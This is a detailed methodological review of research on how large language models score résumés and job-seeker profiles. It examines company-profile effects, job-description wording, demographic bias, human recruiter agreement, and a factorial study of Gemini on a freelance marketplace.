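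A general rise in scores may also come with a change in sensitivity. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three small open-weight models on factual questions with known answers, across 168,000 trials. Cacioli hypothesized that changing the temperature would shift the criterion and leave sensitivity constant, but both changed. A company profile might also change both in a hiring model, and sensitivity could rise or fall.

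### What survives

GPT's large score increases with the copied résumé are the hardest results to dismiss. The figures below show approximately how much a model's average would have to vary between chats with the same prompt, measured as a standard deviation, for each change to lose its significance.

| Résumés | Change | Chat-to-chat standard deviation needed |
|---|---|---:|
| Ten copies | GPT, startup, +27.3 | 9.4 |
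| Ten copies | GPT, multinational, +25.6 | 8.7 |
| Ten different | GPT, startup, +11.7 | 3.9 |
| Ten different | Gemini, multinational, +8.1 | 2.7 |
| Ten different | GPT, multinational, −5.8 | 1.5 |
| Ten copies | Gemini, multinational, +3.9 | 0.8 |

In Webster's audit, the two ChatGPT versions' scores for a single résumé in fresh chats had standard deviations between 1.3 and 4.0 points. If Varshney and Ganuthula's GPT was about as steady, the two largest changes are too big to be chance, and the others could be either chance or real effects. But their ten-résumé chats were much noisier than Webster's. The two largest changes also share a baseline, the chat without a profile, so one odd chat could have produced both. That chat's average of 50.5 was the lowest any model gave in the experiment.

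GPT probably scored this résumé much higher when the prompt included a company profile, which would be a large context effect. But two opposite profiles raised the score by almost the same amount, so this is poor evidence that GPT adapted its score to the employer.

The obvious next step is a replication with many chats per context, but nobody appears to have published one. As of August 2026, Varshney and Ganuthula had posted only their original July 2025 version, with no correction to the p-values, and there seems to be no journal version or published reply. The nearest later work, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* from January 2026, includes a test of whether a matching skill counts for more or less when the client is a large firm. That is a better question than whether the average score went up, but the paper's materials and method are too different to confirm or refute the three-model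 results.

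## Shortening or rewording the job description

Varshney and Ganuthula also shortened the product manager description to the job title, a basic account of the role and the core requirements, removing the detailed responsibilities, the location and the pay. They gave the three models this version without a company profile and had them score only the ten different applicants, not the ten copies of one résumé.

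GPT's average score rose from 64.3 with the full description to 82.9 with the short one. Gemini's rose from 65.4 to 72.0, and Claude's fell slightly from 66.6 to 65.6. GPT's 18.6-point increase is larger than either company profile produced with the same ten applicants. If GPT's scores were spread roughly as the published statistics imply, a cutoff of 75 would pass about two of the ten applicants with the full description and about nine with the short one.

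### Whether GPT's increase was noise

Varshney and Ganuthula describe the increase in GPT's scores as noise. They suggest that missing information made the model's scoring more optimistic when it should have made it more cautious.

If "noise" means random variation, the numbers don't support them. They report no paired test for the short description, but a rough substitute is possible. With the full description, a model's scores for the different applicants typically had a standard deviation of 11 points. With the short one, Claude's standard deviation was 15.1, and the published F of 7.70 then leaves only about 6 points each for GPT and Gemini. (The lowest figure they give for any model is 7.0, so something in the published statistics is slightly off.) Treating GPT's two sets of scores as unrelated gives

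standard error = √(11²/10 + 6²/10) ≈ 4.0

t = 18.6 / 4.0 ≈ 4.7

which is too large to blame on chance differences between individual scores. The same calculation for Gemini gives a t of about 1.7, so its increase could be chance. Each average still comes from a single chat, as in the rest of the experiment. For variation between chats to explain GPT's increase, its averages would need a chat-to-chat standard deviation of about 6 points, and the ChatGPT versions in Webster's audit varied by 1.3 to 4.0. GPT probably did respond to the shorter text.

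"Noise" could also mean that the higher scores were misleading, but that requires some reason to think they were wrong. Roy and colleagues found that applicants usually score lower when their résumés omit a required qualification, so a description with fewer requirements gives them fewer ways to fall short. Lo and colleagues built their screening system on the principle that one résumé should get different scores for different jobs. For example, an applicant with little experience should score higher on work experience for an HR internship than for HR director.

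Suppose a model's score is the share of items in the job description that a résumé supports. The full description lists three core requirements and seven duties, and the short one lists only the core requirements.

| Applicant | Core requirements met | Duties shown | Score, full description | Score, short description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 60 | 100 |
| Shaw | 2 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 90 | 67 |

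The average rises from 75 to about 83 even though the model isn't scoring more leniently. The two applicants also swap ranks. Both sets of scores are correct for the description the model had, but the job still involves all seven duties, so the scores based on the short version rank applicants for a job the employer isn't offering. An employer who edits a posting halfway through recruitment should rescore everyone, and shouldn't apply one cutoff to vacancies whose descriptions differ in their level of detail.

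The call for caution is also less obvious than it sounds, because the résumés were as complete as before and the model lacked only information about the job. That is a reason to be less sure of every score, but it isn't evidence against any applicant.

But fewer requirements don't automatically mean higher scores. Claude's average didn't rise, and Varshney and Ganuthula found no comparable increase among their human recruiters. Claude may have filled in the missing duties from what it had learned about product managers in general, as a human recruiter probably would. Varshney and Ganuthula published only averages, but individual scores could help show whether GPT was counting unmet requirements. If it was, applicants who lacked experience in the deleted duties should have gained most, and those with experience in all of them should have gained little.

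They also interpret the standard deviation of 15.1 in Claude's scores as a sign that it applied its criteria inconsistently. That may be so, but the scores were for ten different people, and a model that separates strong applicants from weak ones will also produce widely spread scores. An employer might well prefer such scores to GPT's, which clustered in the low eighties.

### Finding out which deletion mattered

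Even if GPT's increase is real and reasonable, the experiment can't show what caused it, because at least four things changed at once. Removing the duties left applicants with fewer ways to fall short. Removing the pay took away a clue to how senior the job is, and removing the location meant a model could no longer mark someone down for living elsewhere. The prompt also got shorter, which could itself have affected the scores.

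A better design would keep the core requirements fixed and include or omit the duties, pay and location independently. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the description, a full factorial design. The effect of the duties is the average score across the four versions that include them, minus the average across the four that don't. The same calculation gives the effects of pay and location. The design can also detect interactions. For example, the salary might matter only when the duties are missing, because it's then the best remaining clue to the level of the job. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* likewise varies features of a client's brief separately.

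Each version of the job description would need many separate sessions. The résumés should include some applicants with experience of the deleted duties and some without. Otherwise the test can detect an overall shift in scores but can't show whether the right applicants gained.

The effect of length is harder to isolate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports an attempt using automatically generated longer and shorter versions of résumés. The shorter versions left out achievements and details of past duties, and a few left out entire jobs, so the test couldn't show whether length itself affected the model's decisions. Shortening a job description causes the same problem, because most cuts also make it less demanding.

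Two extra versions of the job description would help separate the effect of losing requirements from the effect of reducing length or detail. One would compress the seven duties into a single sentence that still names them all. The other would replace the duties with an equally long passage irrelevant to hiring, such as a history of the office building. If GPT's scores rise only with the irrelevant passage, the lost requirements are the likely cause. If they rise only with the compressed duties, the likely cause is length or level of detail.

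Someone also has to check that the compressed version keeps every requirement. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations* uses a fixed, rule-based check to reject any rewritten résumé that alters the underlying evidence, before a model scores it. An employer could do the same with job descriptions by listing the requirements first and discarding any rewording that adds, drops or weakens one.

### Assertive and caring language

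Changing the words of a posting raises a similar difficulty, since different words often describe a different job. In September 2026, Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested wording directly in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They used six small open-weight models: Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 8B, Phi 3 Mini and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results may not carry over.

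In the recruiter set-up, the prompt gave a model a job opening and asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. The candidate's profile stated a gender or a race, then said that the person was exploring new opportunities and that no other background was available. With no résumé, the model had only the posting and the demographic label to go on. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as matching jobs to people, as a job board does, rather than screening applicants. They acknowledge that giving so little information about candidates probably makes the effects larger.

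For gender, the researchers wrote 40 job postings with help from Gemini 3 Flash. Twenty used "agentic" words such as *competitive*, *dominant* and *decisive*, which earlier research associates with male stereotypes. The other twenty used "communal" words such as *supportive*, *cooperative* and *compassionate*, which it associates with female stereotypes.

Across the six models, women's average score was 6.72 for agentic postings and 7.53 for communal ones, a highly significant difference. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, which was not a significant difference. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic language penalises women. As with Gemini and Claude, that conclusion requires testing whether women's 0.8-point difference is larger than men's 0.3-point difference, not just whether each is significant. The published effect sizes suggest a p-value of around 0.02 or lower for that test, so the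 effect of wording probably does differ between women and men. This estimate treats the 120 scores in each group as independent, though they come from only 20 postings, each scored by six models.

"Penalty" may also be the wrong word. Women scored 0.13 points below men for agentic postings and 0.42 points above men for communal ones, so most of the interaction comes from models recommending caring, cooperative jobs more strongly to women. Without neutral postings for comparison, we can't tell how much of the interaction is a penalty in agentic postings and how much is a bonus in communal ones.

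The larger problem is that the two sets advertise different jobs. The agentic titles include regional director, investment associate and manufacturing supervisor, while the communal ones include receptionist, early childhood assistant and patient care coordinator. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tried to address this by showing the models only part of each posting. With the description alone, the gap between the two styles was still 0.69 points for women and 0.28 for men. With the title alone, neither gap was significant. They conclude that the description drives the effect, which is fair, but the description still reveals the kind of job. Supervising a plant floor is recognizable as factory work, and so is "affectionate supervision" of young children as childcare. Showing that wording matters requires describing the same job, with the same duties, in both styles.

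A much larger study has the same limitation. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) gave several open-weight models 332,044 real job postings from an Indian government portal. For each posting, the model chose which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", to interview. The share of interviews going to women ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Llama 3.1 chose the woman 41% of the time, and individual words in the postings explained nearly half of the variation in how likely it was to do so. It chose women more often when a posting mentioned empathy, writing or flexible hours, and men more often when it mentioned coding, aggression, frequent travel or night shifts.

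Those results come from real postings and agree with Kitahara and Yamaguchi's. But night shifts are a feature of the job, so an employer can't remove them by choosing softer language. The correlations show which postings need checking, and the test would be to rewrite one and see whether the choice changes.

### Inclusive and exclusionary language

Kitahara and Yamaguchi's race experiment is better controlled. They wrote 20 pairs of postings, each pair with the same job title. One version used inclusive language about equal opportunity, structured interviews and welcoming under-represented groups. The other used what they call coded exclusion, which means requesting polish, tradition and cultural similarity without mentioning race. A software engineer, for instance, should "fit seamlessly into our tight-knit engineering culture". A company profile might contain similar language.

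The recruiter set-up gave these average scores:

| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive posting | Exclusionary posting | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |

Every group's average score fell significantly when the posting used exclusionary rather than inclusive language, and Black candidates' fell most. Their lead over White candidates shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for non-White candidates, but White candidates had the lowest average under both kinds of posting.

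Individual models also behaved in opposite ways. Gemma 3 scored non-White candidates up to 2.03 points above White ones under inclusive postings, while Mistral scored them 1.27 points below under exclusionary postings. An employer using Mistral with a posting about cultural fit would have a serious problem that the pooled results don't show.

These postings differ in content as well as style, even though the titles match. Several of the inclusive ones explicitly encourage applications from candidates of colour or from immigrant communities. If the task is to recommend jobs, a model can reasonably recommend such a posting more strongly to the candidates it invites. Favouring those candidates in screening wouldn't be reasonable, because an invitation to apply isn't evidence of who is better qualified. The study can't show whether the models would have the same preference when screening. It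 also lacks a posting with neither kind of language, which would show whether the inclusive wording raised scores, the exclusionary wording lowered them, or both.

### The simulated job seekers

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also had the same models play job seekers with a stated gender or race and rate their interest in the job in each of the same postings from 1 to 10. These ratings aren't judgments of applicants, so they have no direct bearing on screening, and they are weak evidence of how real job seekers behave.

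The gender effect mostly disappeared. Simulated women rated agentic postings 8.35 and communal ones 8.47, while simulated men rated them 8.46 and 8.22. The race effect remained, with exclusionary language lowering interest by 0.68 points for White personas, 1.08 for Asian American, 1.25 for Hispanic American and 1.60 for Black personas. Unlike in the recruiter set-up, Black personas had the lowest score under exclusionary wording, at 6.88 compared with 7.42 for White personas.

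They then repeated the job-seeker test without stating a race, and interest fell by 0.73 points, almost exactly as much as for White personas. They infer that the explicit racial label causes the extra drop for the other groups. That inference is sound for simulated job seekers, but they didn't run the unlabelled version in the recruiter set-up, so it's unknown how much of the recruiter results comes from the wording alone.

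### Full postings with full résumés

Few published experiments change a posting's length, detail or listed requirements while keeping the résumés fixed. The closest is *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. The prompt described each job only by its title. Each résumé had randomly drawn experience, education and skills, plus a name that signalled gender and race.

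On the 100-point scale, Black women scored 0.38 points higher than comparable White men, White women scored 0.22 points higher, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower. With a cutoff of 80, these gaps would change the chance of being hired by 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

An and colleagues then added a full, real posting for each job, once with its equal-opportunity statement and once without. They report that the demographic gaps were robust to both changes. Going from a bare title to a complete posting is a far bigger change in detail than the one Varshney and Ganuthula tested. But An and colleagues were checking the gaps between groups, and their result doesn't settle whether a fuller description makes a model stricter or changes which applicants rank highest.

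An and colleagues' result suggests some caution about Kitahara and Yamaguchi's. An equal-opportunity statement didn't overturn GPT-3.5's pattern of small gaps, whereas inclusive wording coincided with gaps of more than a point on a ten-point scale in the newer study. The two studies used different models, but also different materials. An and colleagues gave their model a whole résumé and a normal posting that included the statement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave their models no résumé, and many of their inclusive postings contained little besides hiring policy, so the models' answers had to depend on the wording and the label.

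## How human recruiters responded to the same profiles

Varshney and Ganuthula also sent the résumés and company profiles to three recruiters, whom they call experts. Expert 1 had recruited for multinationals for more than eight years and specialised in structured hiring and formal credentials. Expert 2 had six years of experience with startups, and Expert 3 had ten years with both. All three regularly reviewed résumés for product management jobs.

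The experts' task differed slightly from the models'. The models' prompt gave no indication that other employers were involved. The experts got an email that listed all four conditions (job description only, multinational, startup and shortened description) and asked them to create a marking scheme out of 100 "for each case". So they knew that the employer varied, and the request for a scheme for each case may have suggested that the schemes should differ. The ten copies are also an odd test for people, who will probably notice that the résumés are identical.

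### What each expert did with the profiles

Expert 1 didn't use fixed weights but gave each résumé an overall score based on professional experience, considering keywords, the relevance and length of the applicant's experience, range of industries and technical skills. Varshney and Ganuthula say Expert 1's scores barely changed with the employer. But they publish no t-tests for the experts and no expert averages under either company profile, so readers can't check this claim or compare Expert 1's stability with Claude's.

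Expert 2 wrote a new scoring scheme for each case. With no company profile, Expert 2 assigned points according to the responsibilities in the job description. For the multinational, relevant experience counted for 50%, industry experience for 25% and familiarity with tools for 25%. For the startup, relevant experience rose to 75%, industry experience stayed at 25%, and familiarity with tools was dropped. Expert 2 explained that a startup has no standard training, so a new hire has to be mature enough to take responsibility from the start.

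A change like this could matter a lot even if the average score stayed the same. Suppose Hale has more relevant experience, but Iyer knows the industry and its tools better. Suppose also that "industry experience" and "industry fit" mean the same thing.

| Applicant | Experience | Industry | Tools | Multinational score | Startup score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hale | 80 | 60 | 50 | 67.5 | 75 |
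| Iyer | 60 | 80 | 90 | 72.5 | 65 |

Iyer ranks first for the multinational and Hale for the startup, but the average is 70 both times.

They regard Expert 2's approach as a real understanding of the two employers and GPT's as mechanical reweighting. However, Expert 2 also reweighted, and the clearest difference is that Expert 2 gave a reason. GPT's prompt asked how it had divided the points, not why. Expert 2's reason is good, but another recruiter could read the same startup profile and put more weight on willingness to learn, since the staff mostly teach themselves.

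Expert 3 gave 45% of the weight to relevant work experience, 35% to skills, 10% to education and 10% to the quality of the résumé throughout. In some later conditions, Expert 3 scored all ten product managers zero. Varshney and Ganuthula suggest fatigue or a problem with the method, but don't say which conditions were affected. The zeros are almost certainly missing data rather than Expert 3's opinion of the applicants.

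The three experts responded to the company profile in different ways, so their responses can't define the correct one. Claude's steady average scores look right if Expert 1 is the standard, but using Expert 2 would favor a model that changes its criteria. Averaging the experts would give a compromise that none of them proposed. With only one person from each background, it's also impossible to tell whether Expert 2 adapted because of the years in startups or for some personal reason.

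### Whether the experts scored lower than the models

In Varshney and Ganuthula's figures, some experts' averages are higher than models' averages, which contradicts their statement that the experts' averages were lower in every condition. For the copied résumé without a company profile, Expert 1 averaged 42.5, but Experts 2 and 3 averaged 60.0 and 62.5, above GPT's 50.5. With the shortened job description, the experts averaged 43.0, 68.5 and 45.0, so Expert 2's average was above Claude's 65.6. They also report expert averages as high as 90.0, while no model's average exceeded 82.9.

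The shortened description didn't raise the experts' scores by anything like the 18.6 points it added to GPT's. Varshney and Ganuthula say the experts kept their standards or made them slightly stricter. They don't publish the experts' averages for the same ten résumés with the full description, but they give each expert's average across conditions: 47.5, 65.8 and 41.3, leaving out Expert 3's zeros. With the short description, Expert 1's average was 4.5 points lower than this overall average, while Experts 2 and 3 were 2.7 and 3.7 points higher than theirs. These differences are small, and only Expert 1's suggests stricter scoring.

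The statistical tests of humans against models have more serious problems. Each compares the average scores of all six evaluators.

| Résumés | Context | F | Published p |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ten copies | No profile | 15.23 | 0.0015 |
| Ten copies | Multinational | 18.67 | 0.0007 |
| Ten copies | Startup | 12.45 | 0.0065 |
| Ten different | No profile | 12.34 | 0.0015 |
| Ten different | Multinational | 15.67 | 0.0007 |
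| Ten different | Startup | 11.89 | 0.0065 |
| Ten different | Shortened job description | 18.23 | 0.0002 |

The same three p-values appear for both sets of résumés, although the F statistics differ. A larger F should always give a smaller p-value here, but an F of 12.45 is listed with a p-value of 0.0065 and an F of 12.34 with 0.0015. None of the p-values is close to correct. With six evaluators and 60 scores, even the smallest F in the table gives a p-value of about 0.00000009, and a p-value of 0.0015 would need an F of about 4.6.

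Correcting the p-values would make every result more significant, but at least one of the F statistics is also doubtful. For the copied résumé without a profile, the F statistic, the published averages and the spread of the models' scores together imply that the experts' scores had a typical standard deviation of about 6 points, but the smallest that Varshney and Ganuthula report for any expert is 8.2.

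Expert 3's zeros may also have inflated some of the results. All seven tests have 54 degrees of freedom, which implies 60 scores. If so, every test includes ten scores from Expert 3, even in the conditions where all ten were zero. One evaluator averaging zero would produce a large F even if the other five agreed closely.

Even with correct p-values, these tests couldn't show that humans differ from models, because the experts also differed among themselves, by up to 20 points on the copied résumé. A fairer test counts each evaluator as one observation, because the question is about humans and models in general. For the copied résumé without a profile, the models average 64.2 and the experts 55.0 (p-value about 0.38). For the shortened description, the averages are 73.5 and 52.2 (p-value about 0.09). Three evaluators on each side are too few to establish or rule out a real difference.

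### A gap in scores and a different order

If a recruiter scored every applicant 30 points lower than a model did, both would still choose the same people to interview, unless the employer applied the same cutoff to both sets of scores. A model that matched the recruiter's average score but ranked the applicants in reverse would be far worse for the employer.

Correlations between evaluators' scores would distinguish these cases. Varshney and Ganuthula write in their methods section that they calculated such correlations, but they report none. So nothing they published tests their claim that models and experts would advance different applicants.

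In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Findings of NAACL, 2025), Vaishampayan and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with human ratings for 736 résumés submitted to real job openings. They found small correlations and concluded that the two kinds of rating aren't interchangeable. Changes to the prompt, such as asking the model to reason step by step, improved its ratings. GPT-4 is now several generations old. The study was also observational, so it can't show how either the model or the people would respond to a different employer.

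A small correlation also doesn't show whether GPT-4 misjudged the applicants or the human ratings were too noisy to correlate strongly with anything.

### How much recruiters agree with one another

Human ratings of résumés can be very noisy. In *Delegation in Hiring*, Cowgill and Perkowski (2024) paid 54 U.S. recruiters to each assess 16 fictitious applications for a software engineering job. Two recruiters independently assessed each set of materials. Their estimates of an applicant's chance of passing the interview correlated at only about 0.11, and their callback decisions at about 0.08.

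Noise in the human ratings limits how well any model can appear to do. If two recruiters are equally reliable and make unrelated errors, the highest correlation that a perfect judge could have with one of them is

√(correlation between the two recruiters) = √0.11 ≈ 0.33

An employer who saw a correlation of 0.33 would probably conclude that the model was poor, even if it had judged every applicant correctly. Averaging many recruiters' ratings raises the highest correlation an accurate model could reach, but three experts is a small group.

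Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, report somewhat better agreement. They had 76 technical recruiters each judge about 30 résumés from real engineers. Two recruiters who saw the same résumé agreed 64% of the time on whether to interview the candidate. Recruiters said yes to 62% of candidates, so random decisions at that rate would agree about 53% of the time. Two recruiters' estimates of the same candidate's chance of passing a technical interview differed by 41 percentage points on average. The recruiters were asked to judge as they would in their current jobs, so some of this disagreement may come from having different employers in mind.

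Lerner and Bergman compared the same recruiters' decisions with whether each engineer passed a first mock interview, and found that the recruiters were right 55% of the time. The result comes from the blog of interviewing.io, a company that runs mock interviews, and passing a mock interview isn't the same as doing well in a job. But outside researchers helped run the study, and recruiters earned extra for accurate predictions.

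Recruiters' explanations of their decisions may be no more reliable than a model's. Recruiters most often said they rejected someone for a missing skill, but the strongest predictor of rejection was never having worked at a well-known technology company. Expert 2 also reported giving experience a 75% weight, but nobody has checked that figure against Expert 2's scores.

People agree more when the difference between applicants is obvious. Roy and colleagues showed human judges pairs of résumés in which the second version had lost a required qualification or gained a preferred one, with the edit highlighted. The judges' preferences had a correlation of 0.56 with the intended order. This supports the edits overall, but a fair number of judgments didn't match the intended order even though the edits were highlighted.

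Very high agreement between recruiters and a model can be a sign that the recruiters' judgments weren't independent. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that recruiters' recorded judgments matched the labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mini in 924 of 927 cases. But the recruiters had seen the deployed system's prediction before confirming or changing it, and the paper describes the result as operational consistency, not blinded accuracy. An employer who wants to check a model against human ratings has to collect them before anyone sees the model's answer.

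### Whether recruiters change their criteria for the employer

Cowgill and Perkowski's experiment is the closest human equivalent to adding a company profile. They randomly assigned each recruiter one of nine hiring managers, who would supposedly interview the applicants. Eight had a stated education and a name that suggested a gender and race, and the ninth's details were hidden. None of these characteristics detectably changed the overall callback rate, but some combinations of applicant and manager had unusually high or low callback rates. For instance, Black women were called back least often when the manager was a white man.

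That looks like reordering, but the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest. Cowgill and Perkowski call this analysis exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance. There were 144 combinations but only 54 recruiters, and tests of this kind are unreliable when there are more effects to estimate than independent people. Each combination also had only six callback decisions, each from a different recruiter, and those recruiters would have agreed little about the same manager.

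In *Are entrepreneurs penalized during job searches?*, Ding, Lee and Shapiro (2023) asked 275 recruiters to choose among equally strong résumés from people whose last job was as a founder or an executive. Founders were about 23–29% less likely to be the top choice. The penalty was smaller among recruiters who wanted to start a company, and this difference was greater for recruiters at small firms. Ding and colleagues didn't assign recruiters to firms, though, so small firms may attract different recruiters.

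Both of these comparisons are between evaluators, since no recruiter judged the same applicants for two employers. Varshney and Ganuthula's experts did judge the same applicants for different employers, which is the best feature of the human part of their experiment. Repeating it with several dozen recruiters and publishing every score would show whether experienced people reorder applicants consistently when the employer changes. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* proposes comparing recruiters with a model on identical invented profiles, using incentives that reward honest answers.

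An employer who trains a model to imitate human judgment has to decide whose judgment to copy. Cowgill and Perkowski surveyed about 250 software engineering managers about similar applicants and compared their answers with the recruiters'. A degree from an elite university raised the chance of an interview by 21 percentage points with the recruiters but only 5 with the managers. The managers were answering hypothetical questions, but they're the people recruiters are supposed to be choosing for. A model trained to imitate the recruiters would give elite degrees about four times as much weight as the managers did.

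## A freelance marketplace tests 172,800 combinations

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, by Morgane Hoffmann and four colleagues, measures how much weight a model gives to about ten attributes of freelancers' profiles. They also varied the client, so their experiment can show whether a different employer changes which attributes help an applicant. They presented the paper at a workshop in September 2025 and posted it online in January 2026.

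All five researchers work for Malt, a large European marketplace where companies hire freelancers. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, partly because Malt was already using it. The company therefore has an interest in the results, though some are awkward for it. Google has since released several newer models.

### Building the briefs and profiles

A client on Malt describes the work in a project brief. The researchers wrote 16 briefs for a web developer, and varied four things:

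- a large corporation or a small or medium-sized business
- remote work allowed or on-site work required
- full-time or three days a week
- a man's or a woman's name for the recruiter

With two options for each, there were 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 briefs. Every brief offered €400 a day for six months' work in banking and insurance, and required at least five years' experience and the same programming skills.

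The freelancers' profiles varied in skills, years of experience, daily rate, working preferences, education, past employers and reputation on the platform. Each name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man. Pairing 10,800 profiles with 16 briefs gives 172,800 combinations. Gemini scored each combination three times, in separate calls.

This is a full factorial design. Among real freelancers, those with more experience also tend to charge more and to have completed more projects, which makes it hard to tell which of these traits a model is rewarding. Here, the freelancers with one year's experience charge the same mix of rates as those with nine. The drawback is that some of the combinations are unlikely, such as a beginner with no completed projects who charges €500 a day.

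The options that Hoffmann and colleagues list multiply to 21,600 profiles, exactly twice the number they report. They don't explain the difference. Perhaps they left out half of the combinations, or tied two attributes together, in which case the effects of those two attributes would be harder to separate.

The researchers asked Gemini for the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10, followed by a justification of at most two sentences. They say that asking for an explanation can improve a model's performance. But Gemini had to write the score first, so the justification could not improve it.

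Only 2.48% of the combinations got different scores across the three runs, and those scores never differed by more than a point. That rules out the chat-to-chat variation that makes Varshney and Ganuthula's results hard to interpret. It's weaker evidence of consistent scoring, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness. Slightly rewording the same brief might still have changed the scores.

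### Recovering the weights from the scores

The researchers used regression to estimate how much each attribute counted. They started from a reference candidate: a European man with a master's degree, the right skills and experience, a matching rate and a strong reputation. They then modelled every score as

score = reference score + sum of the weights for each departure from the reference

Regression finds the weights that minimize the total squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. In a balanced design like this one, each weight is the difference between two averages. For example, the weight for too little experience is the average score of profiles with one year of experience minus the average score of profiles with five.

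*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* reports these weights for developers:

| Departure from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---:|
| One year's experience, not five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| Distantly related skills | −0.69 |
| One completed project, no badge | −0.56 |
| Daily rate off target (largest penalty) | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work, brief requires on-site | −0.50 |
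| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Part-time mismatch | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Nine years' experience, not five | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree, not master's | −0.06 |
| Woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

The paper prints a sample profile that shows how the weights add up. Marie has one year's experience, closely related skills and one completed project without a badge, and she charges €450 a day. The percentages that the researchers give alongside some of their weights imply a reference score of about 8.4. Using the smallest penalty they mention for an off-target rate, 0.3, Marie should score about

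8.4 − 2.25 − 0.3 − 0.56 − 0.3 ≈ 5.0

These are weights that Gemini acted on, unlike the percentages GPT and Claude gave when Varshney and Ganuthula asked them to explain their scores.

The weighted sum accounts for 90% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.90). A random forest, a more flexible method that can pick up interactions, reached an R² of only 0.93. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that Gemini scored largely as if it were adding up points.

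One weight in the table already depends on the client. A freelancer who prefers remote work loses half a point when the brief requires on-site work and nothing when it allows remote work. This context effect reorders candidates for a sensible reason. But the brief states the requirement, so Gemini only had to detect a mismatch. It's harder to know how scores should reflect a fact about the client that isn't a requirement, such as its size.

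### How a brief can change a weight

Suppose a model penalises missing experience more when the client is a large firm. A single weight for experience would hide this, because it averages over large and small firms. The researchers therefore added an interaction term. For firm size and experience, their equation comes down to

score = α + δm + ηb + λ(m × b) + other attributes

Here m is 1 if the freelancer has too little experience and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the client is a large firm and 0 if it's a small one. The penalty for too little experience is δ at a small firm and δ + λ at a large one. Because η shifts every freelancer's score by the same amount, only λ can change their ranking.

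With invented values of α = 8, δ = −2, η = −0.2 and λ = −0.5, an otherwise ideal freelancer would get these scores:

| Client | Enough experience | Too little experience | Penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small firm | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Large firm | 7.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 |

A hypothetical applicant, Lund, is ideal except for having too little experience. Another, Moss, has enough experience but has other weaknesses that lower the score by 2.3 points at either firm. Lund scores 6.0 and Moss 5.7 at the small firm, but Lund scores 5.3 and Moss 5.5 at the large firm, so the order reverses. If Moss's other weaknesses lowered the score by only one point, Moss would rank first at both firms, because an interaction of half a point can reverse the order only when the applicants' scores are already close.

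An R² of 0.90 can't rule out an interaction like this. Half the briefs came from large firms and a third of the profiles had too little experience, so a λ of −0.5 would add

0.5² × (½ × ½) × (⅓ × ⅔) ≈ 0.014

to the variance of the scores. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, which makes their total variance about 1.69. The interaction would account for 0.8% of it, and including it would raise R² from 0.900 to about 0.908. A model can look almost perfectly additive and still put different people on the shortlist for different clients.

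### Large firms and remote projects

The briefs did change Gemini's weights. When the client was a large firm, Gemini penalised freelancers more heavily for missing experience, for daily rates above or below the target, and for working arrangements that didn't match the brief.

Skills, experience and reputation counted for more in remote projects. For full-time projects, Gemini penalised missing experience and mismatched hours more, but penalised a mismatch over remote work less. The recruiter's gender made no significant difference.

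Hoffmann and colleagues plot these interactions, but their discussion gives only the directions. The R² puts an upper limit on the sizes, but the limit is too high to be much use. If the interaction between firm size and experience were the only thing the weighted sum missed, it could be as large as 1.7 points, against a main effect of 2.25. The true figure is probably far lower, since the interactions whose sizes they do report, between candidates' own attributes, are all below 0.1. An interaction that small would change the order of two freelancers only if they were almost tied.

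The effect, though statistically significant, also might not hold for other large firms. Eight briefs came from large firms and eight from small ones, apparently all built on the same project description. The sample brief signals size by calling the client a "CAC40 company", one of the 40 leading firms on the Paris stock exchange, and saying it has 1,000–4,999 employees. Such a firm is prestigious as well as large, and Gemini could have responded to either trait. Testing several descriptions of each kind of firm would show how much the effect depends on that phrase.

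The researchers also offer economic explanations. They suggest that recruiters want stronger guarantees of quality from remote freelancers because they can't watch them work. The extra sensitivity to rates at large firms surprised the researchers, since these firms usually have more flexible budgets. They propose that corporate clients may treat a market rate as a sign of a sophisticated candidate.

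These are reasonable explanations of why a recruiter might behave this way, but the experiment measured only how Gemini's scores changed. The explanation for remote work could be tested by adding a sentence that says a manager will review the freelancer's work every day. If concern about supervision causes the extra weight on reputation, that weight should shrink.

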